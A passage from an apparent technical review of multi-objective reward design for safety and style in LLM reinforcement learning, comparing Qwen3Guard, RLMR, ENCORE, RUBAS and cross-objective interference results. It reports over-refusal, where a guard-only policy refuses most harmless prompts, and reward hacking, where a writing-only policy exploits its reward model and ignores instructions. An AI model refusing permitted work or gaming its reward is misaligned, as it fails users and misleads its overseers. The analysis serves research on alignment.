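| Reasoning: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
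| Reasoning: hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model was almost perfectly safe because it refused almost everything. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of these refusals were reasonable. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, it must have refused at least 130 of the 210 harmless prompts in direct mode.

The hybrid model refused less often than the original model. WildGuard still rated about 98% of its responses safe, so it must have answered most harmful requests with something safe other than a refusal. But the LLM judge rated 13.5% of the hybrid's responses unsafe in direct mode and 16.6% in reasoning mode, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only model in both modes. How much safety the hybrid gave up for fewer refusals therefore depends heavily on the grader.

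Both graders may be unreliable. WildGuard was one of the guard models that missed more harm when Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories. The LLM judge may share some of Qwen3Guard's errors, because the Qwen Team used a version of Qwen3-235B to help label Qwen3Guard's training data.

The hybrid model won more comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, so better style could account for some of the gain. In reasoning mode, the hybrid model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, though the Qwen Team concludes that the model kept its general ability.

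The main confound is that the hybrid adds both a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, and either one alone might have prevented the blanket refusals. The treatment of controversial responses may also have changed. The guard-only formula requires a safe label, while the hybrid formula penalises unsafe responses, and the report doesn't specify whether controversial responses count as unsafe. If the hybrid tolerated them, that looser standard could explain part of the drop in safety.

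The experiment shows that a policy needs some incentive besides safety. Because no arm used a single preference reward, we can't conclude from it that separate scores for helpfulness and safety work better than one mixed score.

### RLMR: a writing score and a constraint checker

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, describe a request for a sports-equipment slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. One slogan follows the instructions and scores 8.9 for writing. Another has 16 words and scores 9.0, so a policy trained only on the writing score learns to prefer it.

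RLMR (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards) comes mainly from researchers at Tencent, who released it in August 2025 and later published it at the AAAI conference. It scores each response in two ways. A writing reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, covers literary expression, emotional depth, originality and coherence. This is close to stylistic quality, though originality and emotional depth partly depend on content. Separately, an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, lists the constraints in the request, such as length limits, required formats and restrictions on content, and checks each one. A response passes only if it meets them all.

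Liao and colleagues keep the writing score of a response that passes and subtract a penalty δ from one that fails. They recalculate δ for every group so that every failing response ends up below the average. Suppose a group has *n* responses with writing scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and *k* of them fail. Subtracting δ from each failing response lowers the group's average by $k\delta/n$, so the penalty has to allow for its own effect on the average. To put even the best-written failing response, with score $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$, a margin γ below the new average, the penalty must be at least

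$$\delta = \frac{n\, r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

In the researchers' example, three responses have writing scores of 8, 8 and 3, and the second one breaks a constraint. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5. The second response was 1.7 points above the average and is now 1 point below it, so training makes it less likely.

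The formula has no solution if every response fails, because *n* − *k* is then zero. The researchers discard such groups and draw new prompts. They do the same when all the scores in a group are very high or very low, since the model would learn little from them.

The penalty is milder than a gate. In the researchers' example, the response that breaks the constraint still scores 4, while the dull one that obeys it scores 3. A leak can likewise outscore a refusal in the toast example, where the style scores were 0.9 for the polished leak, 0.5 for the plain toast, 0.85 for the polished, safe toast and 0.2 for the refusal. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52, which lowers the leak's score to 0.38. The new average is 0.48, so the leak is 0.10 below it and the refusal 0.28 below it. Training would therefore discourage the refusal more strongly than the leak, whereas the gate that multiplied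 style by the lowest safety score discouraged the leak more. A developer who used RLMR's method for safety would probably want a penalty well above the minimum.

### Results for RLMR

Liao and colleagues tried every version of the reward on Qwen2.5-32B, using 8,739 creative-writing requests. The fixed-weight version averages the writing score, rescaled from 0 to 1, with a compliance score of 0 or 1. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing. The WriteEval score is how often a model's response beats a reference that human experts selected from responses by six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval measure instruction following.

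| Training reward | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint checker only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Both, fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR, without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
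| Full RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training with the writing reward alone improved writing but made the policy worse at following instructions. Training with the checker alone made writing worse and improved instruction following, except on IFEval, where the score fell slightly. Full RLMR scored higher than the original model on all four benchmarks. It also beat fixed weights on all four with three models, including Qwen2.5-32B, but was slightly behind on ComplexBench with a fourth.

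During training, the writing-only policy reached the highest writing rewards of any version, but its IFEval score dropped below the original model's. Its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and long responses easily break length limits. In a case study from the first version of the paper, the writing-only policy was asked for a concise message from a chief executive to introduce a staff handbook, and it produced a very long and emotional one.

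Liao and colleagues interpret the falling compliance as reward hacking, arguing that the policy exploited the reward model and did not learn to write better. The benchmark results only partly support this, because the policy's WritingBench score rose from 6.14 to 7.05, so its writing may have improved even as compliance fell. But an LLM judge scores WritingBench, and it may favor long, elaborate prose, as the reward model does.

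The human evaluation was less decisive. On 200 writing tasks, people preferred RLMR's response to the writing-only response 45.5% of the time and to the fixed-weight response 33.5% of the time. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

### Fixed weights against the adjusted penalty

With equal weights, a response that breaks a constraint scores at most 0.5 and one that passes scores at least 0.5, so a failing response never outranks a passing one. A failing response can still score above the group average if most responses fail. Suppose three of four responses fail, with writing scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and the fourth passes with a writing score of 0.4. The combined scores are 0.45, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and their average is about 0.34. The well-written failing response therefore has a positive advantage, which RLMR's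 penalty would make negative.

This may explain some of RLMR's lead, but Liao and colleagues tried only one fixed weighting, which is the main confound in this comparison. A larger weight on compliance would have made such cases rarer and might have closed part of the gap.

If the fixed-weight version kept all its groups, the penalty accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.8-point gain on WritingBench, and discarding uninformative groups accounts for the other 0.6. The penalty mattered more for following instructions. It raised ComplexBench scores by 3.9 points and IFEval scores by 3.1, while discarding groups raised ComplexBench by another 1.2 points and lowered IFEval by 0.5.

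The writing reward also mixes style with other criteria, because the people who compared responses for its training considered quality, style, the reader's experience and adherence to the request. The writing-only version is therefore closer to a single mixed score than its name suggests. This makes its result more relevant here, because compliance still fell when the policy trained on that score, even though the annotators had taken instructions into account.

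### From word limits to safety rules

RLMR's constraints are instructions from the user, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. They aren't safety rules, so the experiment is evidence about style and safety only by analogy. The analogy is good in one respect, because in both cases a strict rule about a response can conflict with a learned preference for good writing. RLMR ensures that a response that breaks the rule can't get a positive advantage, however well written it is.

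A program can count words, but deciding whether a toast reveals something private requires knowing the people involved and what the guests already know. A safety score is therefore likely to contain more errors than a word count, and a penalty based on it would sometimes be applied to the wrong response.

Style and safety scores may also conflict less than the two scores in this experiment, where the writing reward favoured long responses and length limits forbade them. A toast can be funny without mentioning a diagnosis, so a policy could learn to leave such details out with little harm to its style. But for other requests, such as a realistic thriller scene about making a poison, the detail that improves the writing may also make it dangerous.

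Another difference is that a safety score usually rewards refusals, as the guard-only results from Qwen3Guard show. RLMR's constraint checker doesn't, because a policy can't satisfy a request for a 15-word slogan by declining to write one. A developer who replaced the checker with a guard model would have to watch for over-refusal, which RLMR's experiment gives no information about.

### The missing comparison

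The three experiments most strongly support the finding that a policy trained on only one of the two scores tends to neglect the other quality. Qwen3Guard's guard-only policy refused nearly everything, the TARS policy trained only on harmful prompts avoided a question about football, and RLMR's writing-only policy ignored instructions. The evidence for using two separate scores instead of one mixed score is weaker. In TARS, the two approaches gave similar trade-offs, and Qwen3Guard didn't include a mixed score. RLMR's writing-only version supports separation, but for instructions, not safety.

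None of these experiments compared a policy trained on separate scores for style and safety with one trained on a single score for both. To make this comparison, researchers could collect several responses to each of a set of open-ended requests, with good and bad writing among both the safe and the unsafe ones. Annotators would judge the same pairs of responses for style, for safety and overall. The researchers would then train one policy on the overall preferences and others on the separate scores, combined with a gate or with a weighted sum at several weights. All the policies would have the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and amount of annotation.

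The researchers would also need to measure the results with graders that didn't supply the rewards, preferably people, and to report style, safety and over-refusal separately. They would need to test several weights because a gate could otherwise outperform a weighted sum only because the sum's weights were badly chosen. Comparing the single score with the best weighted sum would show the effect of scoring style and safety separately, and comparing that sum with the gate would show the effect of making safety a firm requirement.

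## Scoring privacy, bias, toxicity and legality separately

A single safety score can hide changes in its components, just as a single score for style and safety can. If a policy becomes less abusive during training but leaks more private information, its average safety score may stay the same. With one score, a developer also can't put a gate on privacy and a milder penalty on rudeness. More fundamentally, a judge needs different information to recognise each kind of failure.

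### Four kinds of evidence

Toxicity is the easiest of the four to judge from the response alone, because abuse and threats are mostly visible in the words. A judge should still see the request, since a response may quote an insult to explain it.

Privacy depends on who tells what to whom. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which describes a disclosure by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the condition under which it is shared. In one of the paper's cases, a customer had told a finance company to use their personal data only for managing a credit card, but the company then sent them advertising. A message about the card would have been acceptable.

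The same features determine whether the toast violates the neighbour's privacy. If the neighbour told the speaker about the diagnosis in confidence, the toast leaks it. If the neighbour asked the speaker to thank the guests for their support during treatment, the same words may be fine. A judge that sees only the toast can't tell which situation applies, and the user's request may not make it clear either.

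Bias often shows only when someone compares responses to matched prompts, which are identical except for a detail such as a name. Suppose the policy writes two reference letters for Adam and two for Anna from the same record, and a judge scores how strongly each letter praises the candidate's ability. Adam's letters both score 0.8, while Anna's score 0.6 and 0.4. Anna's average is 0.3 lower, even if none of the letters contains a stereotype.

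That gap is awkward to use as a reward because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If a developer subtracts 0.3 from the rewards for both of Anna's letters, the group's average also falls by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. The penalty has to differ between her letters. One option is to penalise each letter by its distance from Adam's average, which lowers the better letter's reward by 0.2 and the worse one's by 0.4.

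Legality varies with place and purpose, but a fixed legality score has to assume one set of rules. For example, advice on secretly recording a phone call may be lawful in one US state and unlawful in another. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that safety depends on culture, jurisdiction and the organisation that runs the model.

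Published lists of safety dimensions overlap with privacy, bias, toxicity and legality but group harms differently. The 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF roughly cover all four. ENCORE weights safety rules, which can include rules on privacy, toxic language and discrimination. Other rewards cover only some of the four or put privacy under a broader heading such as wrongdoing.

### How ENCORE weights safety rules

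A developer with ten safety scores still has to decide how much each should count. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) proposes setting each rule's weight based on how spread out its ratings are.

The researchers started with 100 safety rules and used GPT-4 to help choose ten. One rule, on discrimination, forbids responses that stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. An open model, Llama 3 70B, then rated both responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. The pairs came from hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, datasets that also record which response people preferred.

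They measured the spread of each rule's ratings by its entropy:

$$H_k = -\sum_{z} p_k(z)\,\ln p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that receive rating *z* on rule *k*. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all the ratings are equally common.

Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on hh-rlhf, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the combined data. These correlations are strong, but each was calculated from only ten rules.

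ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, which defaults to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. The reward is the sum of the rule scores, each multiplied by its weight. The table shows the calculation for two invented rules scored on a five-point scale, assuming there are no others.

| Rule | Rated 0 | Rated 0.25 | Rated 0.5 | Rated 0.75 | Rated 1 | Entropy | Weight (τ = 2) | Weight (τ = 0.5) |
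|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one rating | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Evenly spread | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The default setting, τ = 2, changes the weights only moderately. With *n* possible ratings, entropy can't exceed ln *n*, so no rule can have more than √*n* times the weight of another, or about 2.2 times on a five-point scale.

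The researchers trained a multi-head reward model to apply the weights to new responses. It is a language model with one numerical output for each rule, trained to reproduce Llama 3 70B's ratings. Calculating the entropies takes almost no extra computing, and a developer can read the resulting weights directly.

### Why entropy is an imperfect guide

Li and colleagues explain the correlation by comparing a high-entropy rule to random guessing. They also prove that if a rule does not rate preferred responses above rejected ones, fitting the weights to human choices gives that rule a weight close to zero. But entropy measures only how often each rating occurs across all the responses, not whether the rule rates preferred responses higher.

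A rule that gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 would predict every preference correctly. Its ratings would also have the highest possible entropy for two values, because half would be 1 and half would be 0. A rule that gives every response 1 would have zero entropy and predict nothing, yet ENCORE would give it more weight. The link between entropy and accuracy observed in these ten rules may therefore not hold for others.

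### Benchmark results for ENCORE

The researchers tested the reward model on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better response higher. Four of the five tests mainly check whether the model rates refusals of unsafe requests higher than responses that comply. The fifth uses harmless requests from XSTest, for which the better response is the one that answers the request.

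| Reward | Do Not Answer test | XSTest, should answer | All safety tests | All safety tests, second starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One preference score | 84.5 | 13.6 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| One preference score, from an existing reward model | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| One rule chosen at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Ten rules, random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 77.7 |
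| Ten rules, weights from a small neural network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 | – |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 39.0 | 95.6 | 80.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 69.1 | 91.0 | 81.6 | – |

ENCORE had the highest overall score with both starting models. It beat equal weighting by 3.0 points with the first and 5.4 with the second. Most of the 3.0-point lead came from the Do Not Answer test, since the two weightings scored within 0.1 points of each other on the three tests omitted from the table.

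The baselines are a reason for some caution about a lead of that size. With the second starting model, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points, although there was no reason for them to be better. Equal weights also did worse than the stronger of the two single preference scores. Splitting safety into ten rules therefore didn't help by itself, and the result depended on how the researchers combined the rules. Where the ten-rule models did better, it may be partly because they learned from Llama 3 70B's ratings, which the single preference score did not use.

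In XSTest's harmless cases, ENCORE preferred the refusal about 28% of the time, and the weaker single score preferred it 86% of the time. A policy trained on either could learn to refuse harmless requests, though Li and colleagues did not train one. Their tests measure safety and over-refusal, not style.

### Rare but serious violations

Although ENCORE bases its weights on statistics, it gives a high weight to a rule that matters only in a few very serious cases, as long as violations are easy to recognise. If 99% of responses pass a privacy rule and 1% fail, with no ratings in between, the entropy is 0.06. The value of $e^{-H/\tau}$, which determines the rule's share of the total weight, is then 0.97, close to its maximum of 1.

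The danger is greater when a serious violation is hard to judge. If the text doesn't show whether a neighbour agreed to a disclosure, a judge may give similar toasts very different ratings. If its privacy ratings were spread evenly over five points, the value would drop to 0.45, less than half that of the rule with clear verdicts. ENCORE could therefore give the least weight to privacy and legality, which depend on facts outside the text, and the most to toxicity, regardless of how harmful each kind of violation is.

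The weights also depend on which examples the developer collects. Suppose the developer adds enough leaks that half the responses fail the privacy rule. This is a sensible way to teach the reward model to recognize leaks, but it raises the entropy to 0.69 and lowers the value from 0.97 to 0.71, even though the leaks are no less serious and the judge is no less accurate. Low entropy can also be misleading, because a judge that misses every leak rates all responses the same and so appears perfectly consistent.

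ENCORE is still a weighted sum, so one safety dimension can offset another. Suppose the rare privacy rule is one of ten and the other nine each have an entropy of 1. Privacy then has a weight of 0.15. A response that leaks a diagnosis but is perfect on the other nine rules scores 0.85, which is higher than the 0.83 for a response that protects privacy and scores 0.8 on the rest. A developer could use entropy as a rough sign of where the judge is unreliable, and decide separately how serious each violation is.

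### Ten facets and a bonus for friendliness

The ten-facet judge in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* avoids most of this compensation by requiring a response to pass before it can receive any reward for tone. The facets are wrongdoing (which includes invasion of privacy), fraud, hate speech, sexual content involving minors, self-harm, explicit adult content, dangerous medical advice, extremism, political manipulation and misinformation.

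For each facet, the judge assigns probabilities to the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe". The facet score is

$$S_f = \ln P(\text{safe}) - \ln P(\text{unsafe})$$

A response passes if $S_f$ is above 1.0 on most facets and at least −0.5 on all of them. If the judge divides all its probability between the two labels, a score of 1.0 means a 73% probability of being safe and −0.5 means 38%.

An unsafe response then scores −1, a safe one +1.25, and a safe and friendly one +2.5. If a group contains one response of each kind, only the unsafe response scores below the group's average. If it contains two curt refusals and one friendly refusal, the average is 1.67 and the curt ones score below it. Friendliness therefore affects training once the responses are safe, but it can't raise the score of an unsafe one.

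"Friendly" covers more than tone, because the judge checks whether refusals are constructive, for example by suggesting a legal alternative. The experiments don't compare training with and without the bonus, so they don't measure its effect on style or safety.

The reward also has a separate part for format, which adds 1.25 if the response marks off its reasoning and answer correctly and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. Adding the two parts gives these totals:

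| Verdict | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.25 | −2 |
| Safe | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Safe and friendly | 3.75 | 1.5 |

A well-formatted unsafe response gets the same reward as a badly formatted safe one. This may matter little once the policy has learned the format, but it shows that a gate inside one part of a reward can fail when a developer adds another part outside it.

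The passing rule also allows up to four facets to score between −0.5 and 1.0, so a response can pass even if the judge thinks it probably breaks a rule on one of them. The wrongdoing prompt is poorly suited to some privacy violations, because it directs the judge to look for "concrete, actionable help". That criterion works for a request for help with stalking someone, but a toast that reveals a diagnosis might pass because it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

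The ten facets don't cover bias across matched prompts either. The training method compares average rewards for differently worded versions of one request, but it does this to keep the model safe when a user disguises a harmful request. A similar comparison might help detect bias, though the researchers did not test this.

### Politeness and safety in one sum

A simpler design gives tone its own score and adds it to the safety score. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a separate group at HydroX AI, trained a small reward model to predict four ratings from 0 to 1: politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They call this multi-label reward regression. The reward is the equally weighted sum of the four ratings.

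Politeness is mainly a matter of style, so this reward is one of the few that score an aspect of style separately from safety. But on a harmful request, the actionability score may reward the detail that makes an answer dangerous. Suppose a courteous, detailed answer scores 0.9 each for politeness, meaningfulness and actionability but 0.1 for safety, for a total of 2.8. A curt refusal that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the first three and 1 for safety totals only 2.2, so training would favour the harmful answer.

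Li and colleagues used GRPO to train three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on prompts designed to provoke unsafe responses. All four ratings rose in every model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety increased from 0.62 to 0.82 and politeness from 0.61 to 0.71. These scores are weak evidence because they come from the same reward model used in training. In a small blind test with three annotators and 100 prompts, people preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%.

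The researchers also trained the smallest model with a reward model that predicted only the combined score. This is close to the missing comparison between separate and mixed scores for style and safety. The resulting policy scored 0.72 for safety, compared with 0.70 for the policy trained on four ratings. Its meaningfulness fell by 0.02, while the other policy's rose by 0.04, and it refused slightly more often than necessary.

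Li and colleagues conclude that separate ratings keep the objectives in balance, but their setup gives little reason to expect this. The combined score was the average of the same four ratings, so it already included meaningfulness with the same weight. If both reward models predicted their targets perfectly, they would rank every response identically, and GRPO would produce the same advantages. The small differences probably reflect prediction errors or chance. The reported averages for the smallest model also don't match its four scores, which is another reason not to rely on this result. Separate ratings can help only if a developer does more than average them equally, for example by requiring a minimum safety score, which the researchers mention but did not try.

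### Rewards based on written law

For legality, a developer can take the rules from statutes and check answers against real cases. Hu and colleagues did this with 6,348 cases under the EU's data-protection law (GDPR), the US medical privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU AI Act. The model reads a case, identifies features such as the sender and recipient, and decides whether the law permits the event, prohibits it or does not apply. The reward is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

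The researchers fine-tuned OpenThinker-7B, an open reasoning model, on 5,080 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on the reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that predates GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is from a separate multiple-choice test on the features of each case, such as who sent the information.

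| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average verdict accuracy | Features of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 | 60.69 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 | 71.75 |
| After PPO as well | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 | 75.33 |

Average verdict accuracy rose by 8.58 points, of which 7.65 came from imitating the worked examples and only 0.93 from training on the reward with PPO. If the test set contained a fifth of the cases under each law, PPO produced a net gain of about three correct GDPR verdicts and one correct HIPAA verdict. PPO had a larger effect on how well the model identified the features of a case, adding another 3.6 points. The reward can also have a larger effect when the model hasn't already been trained on worked examples. Without them, PPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the EU AI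 Act by about 20 points.

This reward measures whether the model can judge others' conduct. A model could correctly rule that a clinic broke the law by disclosing a diagnosis, and then disclose someone's diagnosis itself when writing a toast. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such a model can serve as a privacy or legality judge than that training on cases makes a model's own responses lawful. Hu and colleagues also do not address conflicts between laws, which a developer operating in several countries would have to resolve.

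### Rules that change with the setting

A case-based reward needs new cases when the law changes. Jiang and colleagues' Configurable Safety Reward Model instead takes the rules as ordinary text, along with the conversation and the response, and returns a safety score from 0 to 1. A developer can change the rules for a different country or organisation without retraining the reward model.

Jiang and colleagues paired real conversations with altered rules to teach the reward model to follow the text of the rules. For each conversation, a language model proposed one new rule that the response would break and another that it would not. They added these to the existing rules or dropped some of the originals, and changed the correct label to match. They also wrote stricter and looser versions of each rule, so the reward model would learn to treat the same response as less safe under the stricter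 version.

On CoSApien, a benchmark with unusual safety policies, the reward model's F1 score was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best baseline. On DynaBench, which has many rules written by people, the reward model scored 75.8%, compared with 73.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3, which learned a fixed list of harms.

In one test, the researchers took responses that broke a single rule, and the reward model flagged 84.3% of them as unsafe. It still flagged 71.8% when they deleted the rule, but only 13.5% when they replaced the rule with text that explicitly allowed the content. Deleting the rule didn't override the reward model's own safety criteria, so anyone who wants to permit a kind of content has to say so explicitly in the rules.

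Jiang and colleagues also used the reward model to train a small policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, under five sets of rules. As in safe-completions, the reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The table compares their safety scorer with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used in its place, with the REINFORCE++ algorithm. The combined score in the table is also safety multiplied by helpfulness.

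| Setting | Safety: Llama 3.1 / configurable | Helpfulness: Llama 3.1 / configurable | Combined: Llama 3.1 / configurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.92 / 0.77 | 3.80 / 4.75 | 3.48 / 3.60 |
| Film production | 0.87 / 0.81 | 3.49 / 4.93 | 3.11 / 3.98 |
| Game development | 0.87 / 0.80 | 3.59 / 4.72 | 3.10 / 3.71 |
| Language learning | 0.93 / 0.83 | 3.04 / 4.71 | 2.83 / 3.88 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.94 / 0.85 | 4.12 / 4.89 | 3.90 / 4.17 |

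In every setting, the configurable reward model had the better combined score, but the policy trained with it was less safe. Jiang and colleagues attribute this pattern to less over-refusal, which may account for much of the gain in helpfulness. But if a safety boundary is meant to be firm, a higher combined score doesn't justify more violations.

The training algorithm made a large difference. With an offline method that learns from selected pairs of responses, the policies trained using the two scorers were nearly equal in safety, but the configurable scorer still led to the better combined score in all five settings. The experiments measured helpfulness and safety but did not measure style separately.

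### Whether the dimensions and their weights matter

*RUBAS*, which studies agents that use software tools, provides the clearest test of removing safety dimensions one at a time. Its three safety dimensions follow the stages of an agent's work. Tool-use safety covers which tools the agent uses, argument safety covers the inputs it gives them, and response safety covers what it finally tells the user. The fourth dimension is helpfulness.

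The researchers trained the policy with all four dimensions and then with each one left out in turn. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average risk score on four benchmarks, and utility is accuracy on a test of calling software functions.

| Dimensions in the reward | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Without response safety | 72.1% | Nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4% | Nearly unchanged |
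| Without argument safety | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| Without helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4% |

Leaving out response safety or tool-use safety made the policy less safe, so neither made up for the loss of the other. Leaving out argument safety raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered utility by 3.8. The researchers suggest that this dimension teaches the agent to use tools properly, and that without it the agent may look safer while completing fewer tasks.

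The choice of weights mattered much less than whether a dimension was included. Across three policies, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than weights that a language model chose for each task, and utility differed by at most 1 point. But both sets of weights were reasonable attempts to balance the dimensions. Leaving a dimension out, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, changed safety by as much as 12 points.

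*RUBAS* also compares its rubric with two simpler rewards. One uses rules that mainly check whether the agent refused or used a permitted tool, and the other uses a guard model's safe-or-unsafe label. With Qwen3-8B, the average risk score was 15.9% for the rubric, 24.2% for the rules and 26.0% for the guard model, and utility was similar for all three. With Qwen3-14B, the rubric's risk score was only 1.6 points lower than the rules' score. Training GLM-4.7-Flash with the rules or the guard model left it unable to call tools, while training it with the rubric reduced risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

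This result favours detailed rewards, but their having several dimensions may not be the reason. The rubric also has task-specific criteria and a helpfulness score that the guard-model reward lacks. A fairer test would compare the rubric with a reward that combines the same criteria into one pass-or-fail verdict. The experiment also doesn't show whether scoring privacy, bias, toxicity and legality separately would improve a chat model, because it divides safety by where a failure occurs rather than by the kind of harm.

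## Combining separate scores during training: GDPO and its successors

A developer who scores style, privacy and toxicity separately still has to turn those scores into one advantage per response, because GRPO uses only one. Even if every score is accurate, combining them badly can teach the policy to leak private information. Researchers proposed several new ways to combine scores in 2026. Most of their experiments tested trade-offs between correctness and style, such as length and format. Two included a safety reward, but in one the safety score was almost perfect before training began.

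### When a higher total means a lower score

Training raises the combined score, but it can lower one of the scores that make it up. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for when this happens. It uses covariance, which is positive if two scores tend to rise and fall together across responses and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For one training step,

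$$r_m(p^+) - r_m(p) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

Here *p* is the policy before the step, $p^+$ is the policy after it, $r_m(p)$ is the policy's average score on dimension *m*, *s* is the combined score and η is the step size. The last term is negligible when the step is small, so a dimension improves if its covariance with the combined score, averaged over prompts, is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

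The rule holds only if the scores are bounded, the step is small, and the covariance comes from responses that the current policy generates, not from an old dataset. The derivation also assumes an idealised update that raises the combined score while a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. GRPO differs because it clips its updates, ignoring parts that would change a probability too far. Lu and Jiang show that the prediction still holds if clipping removes less than the amount by which the full update would have improved the dimension.

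In the toast example, privacy's covariance with the weighted sum is −0.0125, so a small training step makes leaks more common. Privacy's own variation contributes +0.023 to this figure, but polished toasts in this group tend to be less private, which contributes −0.036 because style has the larger weight. If the developer instead multiplies style by the lowest safety score, privacy's covariance with the product is about +0.097 and style's is +0.016, so both should improve.

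The prediction covers only one step. Suppose the policy can write only these four toasts, starts with each equally likely, and takes repeated steps with η = 1. With the weighted sum, the leak's probability rises from 25% to about 27% after four steps. By then the polished, safe toast is so common that the average combined score exceeds the leak's, and privacy's covariance turns positive. The leak's probability falls to 12% after 20 steps. With the product, the leak's probability is below 3% after four steps. A real policy can write many more toasts, and if it rarely wrote one that was both polished and safe, the leak could keep gaining probability for longer.

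### How common interference was

Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for when training improves some objectives while others get worse. They trained small models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and two for style, which were clear step-by-step structure and brevity. On each of three models, they tried nine established methods of combining the rewards and one of their own.

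A run counted as interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random noise, while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs with REINFORCE++, a simpler relative of GRPO, and in 21 of 30 with GRPO. All but one of the affected runs in each set used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. The third model, Qwen3-1.7B, usually improved on all three objectives, so the method of combining rewards was not the only cause.

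Instability in training could also have lowered accuracy, so Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models for accuracy alone. It finished with 53.5% of its answers correct, compared with 35.9% when they gave all three rewards equal weight. In a separate experiment, news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Negative covariance accompanied only some of these declines. In a model trained to follow instructions, the helpfulness score, a capped word count, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell slightly. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the rule covering only one step. That can't be the whole explanation, because each small, idealised step with positive covariance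 should raise accuracy. The real updates may have been too large, or learning from one prompt may have changed answers to others, an effect the idealised update leaves out.

### What COVER changes

Their own method, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal is too low:

$$\ln \lambda_m \leftarrow \ln \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

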